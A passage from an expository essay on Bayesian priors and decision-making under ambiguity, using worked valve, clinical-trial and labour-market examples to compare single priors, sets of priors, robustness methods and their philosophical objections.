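Giving the adult data full weight turns a harmful result in children into an estimate of substantial benefit. The fixed discount in the next row, called a power prior, reduces the problem but borrows just as much from the adult data whether or not the trials agree. The mixture starts with a 50 per cent probability that the adult result applies to children and otherwise uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A result of 4 in children raises that probability to 83 per cent, and a result of −2 lowers it to 11 per cent.

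The mixture is ordinary Bayesian updating, with a hyperprior on whether the old data are relevant. Other methods in the draft are closer to tuning. An "elastic prior", for example, uses a formula to turn the agreement between the old and new data into a weight, so the prior depends on the data that will update it. The FDA comments that because the formula can be chosen freely, any particular choice may be harder to justify. The mixture has a similar weakness, because its initial 50 per cent probability that the old data are relevant does not come from the trial.

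Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, find many features of the draft "heartening". But according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the trade group BIO complained that the draft emphasises borrowing information in settings where ordinary trials are hard to run, and asked the FDA to go further and recognise Bayesian methods as a general framework.

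### The reference class problem

Sometimes several collections of earlier cases seem relevant and lead to different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an engineer has tested a new valve 20 times without a failure. Valves of the same design have failed in about 10 per cent of tests, and valves from the same manufacturer in about 1 per cent. The engineer expresses these records as Beta(1, 9) and Beta(1, 99) priors for the failure rate, respectively. A Beta(a, b) prior has mean a/(a + b), and after 20 tests without a failure the posterior mean is a/(a + b + 20). The table also includes a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1).

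| Prior | Mean before the tests | Mean after 20 tests without a failure | Prior's probability of no failures in 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9), same design | 10% | 3.3% | 31% |
| Beta(1, 99), same manufacturer | 1% | 0.8% | 83% |
| Uniform | 50% | 4.5% | 5% |

The two records give failure rates that differ by a factor of four. The marginal likelihoods in the last column favour the manufacturer's record over the design record by only 2.7 to 1, which is too little to decide between them. Tuning the prior to fit the data would be worse, because raising b always increases the probability of no failures, and the engineer who did it would conclude that the valve cannot fail.

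More tests will not help much in choosing between the priors. If the valve never fails, the ratio between the two marginal likelihoods cannot exceed 11 to 1, and it takes 891 tests to reach 10 to 1. By then the two estimates are 0.11 and 0.10 per cent, so it no longer matters which prior is right.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The narrowest class here is valves of this design from this manufacturer, but there may be no other such valves. Two other classes do have records, but neither contains the other.

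Probability estimates can differ widely even when they are based on large samples. In May 2010, Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker, John, into five online calculators of heart disease risk. His estimated risk over ten years ranged from 25 to 53 per cent. For Lisa, who had the same habits and test results, it ranged from 11 to 27 per cent. Researchers build such calculators from data on many patients, but they choose different databases, predictors and methods.

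### The part of a prior that data never revise

Enough data would eventually make the prior for the valve unimportant, but for some quantities the prior matters however much data there is. Suppose an instrument has an unknown constant bias b, so that its readings average θ + b, and a million readings average 2. These readings determine the sum almost perfectly but provide no further information about θ. If the priors for θ and b are normal with mean 0, the statistician's conclusion about θ depends on the variances of those priors.

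| Prior variance of θ | Prior variance of the bias | Posterior mean of θ | Posterior variance of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both priors give the sum a variance of 4, so they have the same marginal likelihood, and we can't use it to choose between them. Even the averages from a thousand instruments, each measuring its own θ with its own bias, would show only that the two variances add up to 4.

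Economists often face this situation. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, use the example of a labour market in which shocks to supply and demand move wages and employment together. The data reveal how much each varies and how closely they move together, but many combinations of supply and demand would produce the same pattern. The elasticity of supply, which measures how strongly employment responds to wages when demand shifts, can lie anywhere between

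(covariance of wage and employment growth) / (variance of wage growth)

and

(variance of employment growth) / (covariance of wage and employment growth)

provided that the covariance is positive. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 2. More data make these limits more precise, but they do not narrow the gap between them.

Giacomini and colleagues therefore split the prior into two factors. One covers the quantities that the data reveal, and Bayes' rule updates it normally. The other is the distribution of the unrevealed quantity given the revealed ones, and the data never change it. The data establish only the range from 0.5 to 2, so any preference within that range comes from the prior. Earlier studies may justify such a preference. Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton used estimates from studies of individual workers and firms to choose a prior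 that gives a 90 per cent probability to elasticities between 0.1 and 2.2. Giacomini and colleagues doubt that such evidence can justify the exact shape of a prior, but they would not discard it.

### Choosing without an agreed prior

Suppose a valve failure on the next run would cost 100, and a safeguard that prevents the damage costs 2. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of failure, so the safeguard is worth buying if that probability exceeds 2 per cent.

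| Approach | Expected loss without the safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Design record only | 3.3 | Buy |
| Manufacturer's record only | 0.8 | Don't buy |
| One prior, with even odds on the two records | 1.5 | Don't buy |
| Both priors, worst case | 3.3 | Buy |
| Both priors, midway between best and worst case | 2.1 | Buy |
| Both priors, unanimity | 0.8 to 3.3 | No verdict |
| Best guess of 1.5 with a strong allowance for error | 2.6 | Buy |

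A subjectivist would settle on one prior by asking how probable it is that each record is the right guide. If the engineer starts from even odds, the 20 tests lower the probability of the design record to 27 per cent, and the expected loss is 1.5. The engineer should buy the safeguard only if the design record's probability was at least 70 per cent before the tests. This approach always produces a decision and shows which judgement the decision depends on, but the engineer has to name a probability and may have no good reason for it.

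Savage knew about this difficulty. In a 1957 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper, he wrote that he would adopt a mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, "but I despair of finding one". Gilboa and Marinacci think the difficulty is serious enough to abandon the single prior. Savage's axioms require people to have a probability but don't specify which one, and in their view it may be irrational to base weighty decisions on an arbitrary number.

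The alternative is to keep a set of priors. A worst-case rule then chooses the action whose largest expected loss, over all the priors in the set, is smallest. Statisticians call this gamma-minimax, after the Greek letter for the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the economists' version an axiomatic basis in 1989. The rule explains why Ellsberg's bettors preferred the known urn. If the probability of black in the unknown urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 for a correct bet on either colour is worth 0.3 in the worst case, compared with 0.5 for the known urn.

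Worst-case rules depend heavily on which priors the set includes. If the engineer allows every Beta prior, the probability of failure can still be anything between 0 and 1 after any number of tests, because some prior in the set will be strong enough to outweigh them. In 1996 Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop the theory of imprecise probability, proposed including only priors that carry the weight of a fixed, small number of observations. If that number is two, the range after 20 tests is 0 to 9 per cent, and it narrows as tests accumulate.

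Hill describes two other rules. One takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with weights that express how cautious the person is. The other ranks one action above another only if the first is better under every prior in the set. For the valve, the better action depends on the prior, so this rule leaves the engineer to decide on other grounds.

### A neighbourhood around a best guess

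The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a compromise. The decision maker starts with a best-guess prior and considers alternatives, but counts each alternative for less the further it is from the best guess. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. For a single loss, the cautious value is

κ × log(average of exp(loss/κ) under the best guess)

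where κ sets how quickly the penalty grows with distance. With a best guess of 1.5 per cent for the valve, κ = 1,000 gives an expected loss of 1.6, and the engineer does without the safeguard. With κ = 100 the figure is 2.6, and the engineer buys it. As κ falls towards zero, the calculation approaches a loss of 100, as though the valve were certain to fail.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes the trade-off that motivates such methods. People who consider only their best guess may ignore dangers, while those who consider only the worst outcomes may adopt extreme policies that do badly in ordinary conditions. The method makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to choose κ.

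Giacomini and colleagues choose a limit on relative entropy by asking the researcher for a range of plausible prior means. In the example of the biased instrument, suppose the best guess is the table's first row, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. A limit of 0.5 allows the mean to shift by at most one standard deviation, so it can lie between about −0.4 and 1.4. With squared error, the cautious estimate of θ remains 0.5 because the set is symmetrical around it, so the neighbourhood changes only how much confidence the researcher can claim.

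Info-gap decision theory, a related method, measures how far conditions can depart from an initial estimate before a decision fails. Moshe Sniedovich argues that under deep uncertainty the estimate may be a wild guess, and that testing its surroundings reveals nothing about the other possibilities. His criticism also applies to Hansen and Sargent's approach if the neighbourhood is small compared with the likely error in the best guess. A large neighbourhood avoids this problem but makes the method behave much like a worst-case rule.

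### Updating a set of priors

People who keep a set of priors disagree about how to revise it once data arrive. One rule updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule. Empirical Bayes, at the other extreme, keeps only the prior with the highest marginal likelihood. The two rules give the same result for the instrument's bias and the elasticity of labour supply, because every prior there has the same marginal likelihood, so empirical Bayes discards none.

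Bickel (2014), in *Inference after checking multiple Bayesian models for data conflict*, takes a position between these extremes. He objects to Box's practice of relying on a model once it passes a check, because many other models would usually pass too. He would compare each prior with an alternative, discard those with strong evidence against them, and apply a worst-case or similar rule to all the remaining priors.

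He measures the evidence in bits, so that each bit doubles the odds, and describes three bits, or 8 to 1, as strong. For the valve, suppose the alternative is Beta(1, 99). The evidence is 1.4 bits against Beta(1, 9), which the engineer keeps, and 4.1 bits against the uniform prior, which the engineer discards. The highest probability of failure in the set then falls from 4.5 to 3.3 per cent, so a safeguard costing 4 is no longer worth buying under the worst-case rule.

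Bickel acknowledges that his method uses the data twice, and he aims to control this. The double use is much milder than tuning a prior, because a weak fit is not enough to eliminate a prior. But the statistician has to choose the threshold for elimination, and the method does not supply the starting set of priors.

The method can also be too cautious to be useful. Suppose the data in a gene study like Efron's do not rule out that every gene is null. The highest probability of being null is then 1 for each gene, however large its z-value. Bickel shows that the statistician cannot report any gene in this case, unless a false alarm is less harmful than a missed effect. Even a rule that gives some weight to the best case leads to the same result.

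### Objections to sets of priors

The sure-loss arguments for a single prior have a counterpart against sets of probabilities. The American philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that people who use such sets can turn down a certain gain. Suppose somebody offers you two bets on one draw from the unknown urn. One pays 15 if the ball is black and costs you 10 if it is white. The other reverses the colours. Together they guarantee a gain of 5. If your probability of black ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and you apply the worst-case rule to each bet separately, each is worth 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 10 = −2.5, so you refuse both. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, because any probability of black is above 0.4, which makes the first bet favourable, below 0.6, which makes the second favourable, or both.

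A defender can reply that you should evaluate the two offers together if you know that both are coming. Accepting both gains 5 under every prior in the set, so the worst-case rule recommends it. This avoids the loss, but the value of a bet then depends on which other bets you hold or expect. With a single prior and payoffs in units of utility, you can value each bet on its own.

Another objection is that learning something can make a precise probability vague, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin and draw a ball from the unknown urn, without looking at either. A friend who has seen both tells you truthfully whether the statement "the coin landed heads if and only if the ball is black" is true. Before the friend speaks, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5 under every prior. If the statement is true, heads is as probable as black, which is somewhere between 0.3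 and 0.7. If it is false, heads is as probable as white, which has the same range. On the worst-case rule, the value of a ticket on heads will fall from 0.5 to 0.3 whatever the friend says, so you would pay your friend not to tell you.

Some defenders of sets of priors, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept dilation as reasonable. The friend's message has tied the coin to an urn about which you know nothing, so it would be odd to remain sure that heads has a probability of one half. A Bayesian whose prior for the urn treats black and white alike does remain sure. Hill reports that some economists accept that sets of priors have weaknesses when decisions come in sequence, but think their better treatment of evidence outweighs these weaknesses.

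Hill emphasises a different drawback. Under the worst-case rule, a person with a wider set of priors behaves more cautiously, so an observer cannot tell whether the width reflects ignorance or a dislike of uncertainty. In climate policy, scientists are supposed to supply the beliefs and the public the values. If scientists report a set of priors, the set may include their own attitude to uncertainty. A single prior keeps beliefs, expressed as probabilities, separate from values, expressed as utilities.

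Recent philosophical work has questioned whether evidence ever requires a set of probabilities. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that, on plausible ways of measuring accuracy, people who care only about having accurate beliefs have no reason to adopt imprecise ones. Defenders of sets can answer that accuracy is not the only aim, and that a belief should also reflect how much evidence supports it. Jennifer Carr replied to that idea in 2020. Defenders start by objecting that 0.5 is an arbitrary probability for an urn of unknown composition, but limits of exactly 0.3 and 0.7 are just as arbitrary. Carr suggests instead that people with poor evidence are uncertain which precise probability they ought to have. On that view, the engineer doesn't need a set, but does need to decide how much confidence to place in each of the two records.
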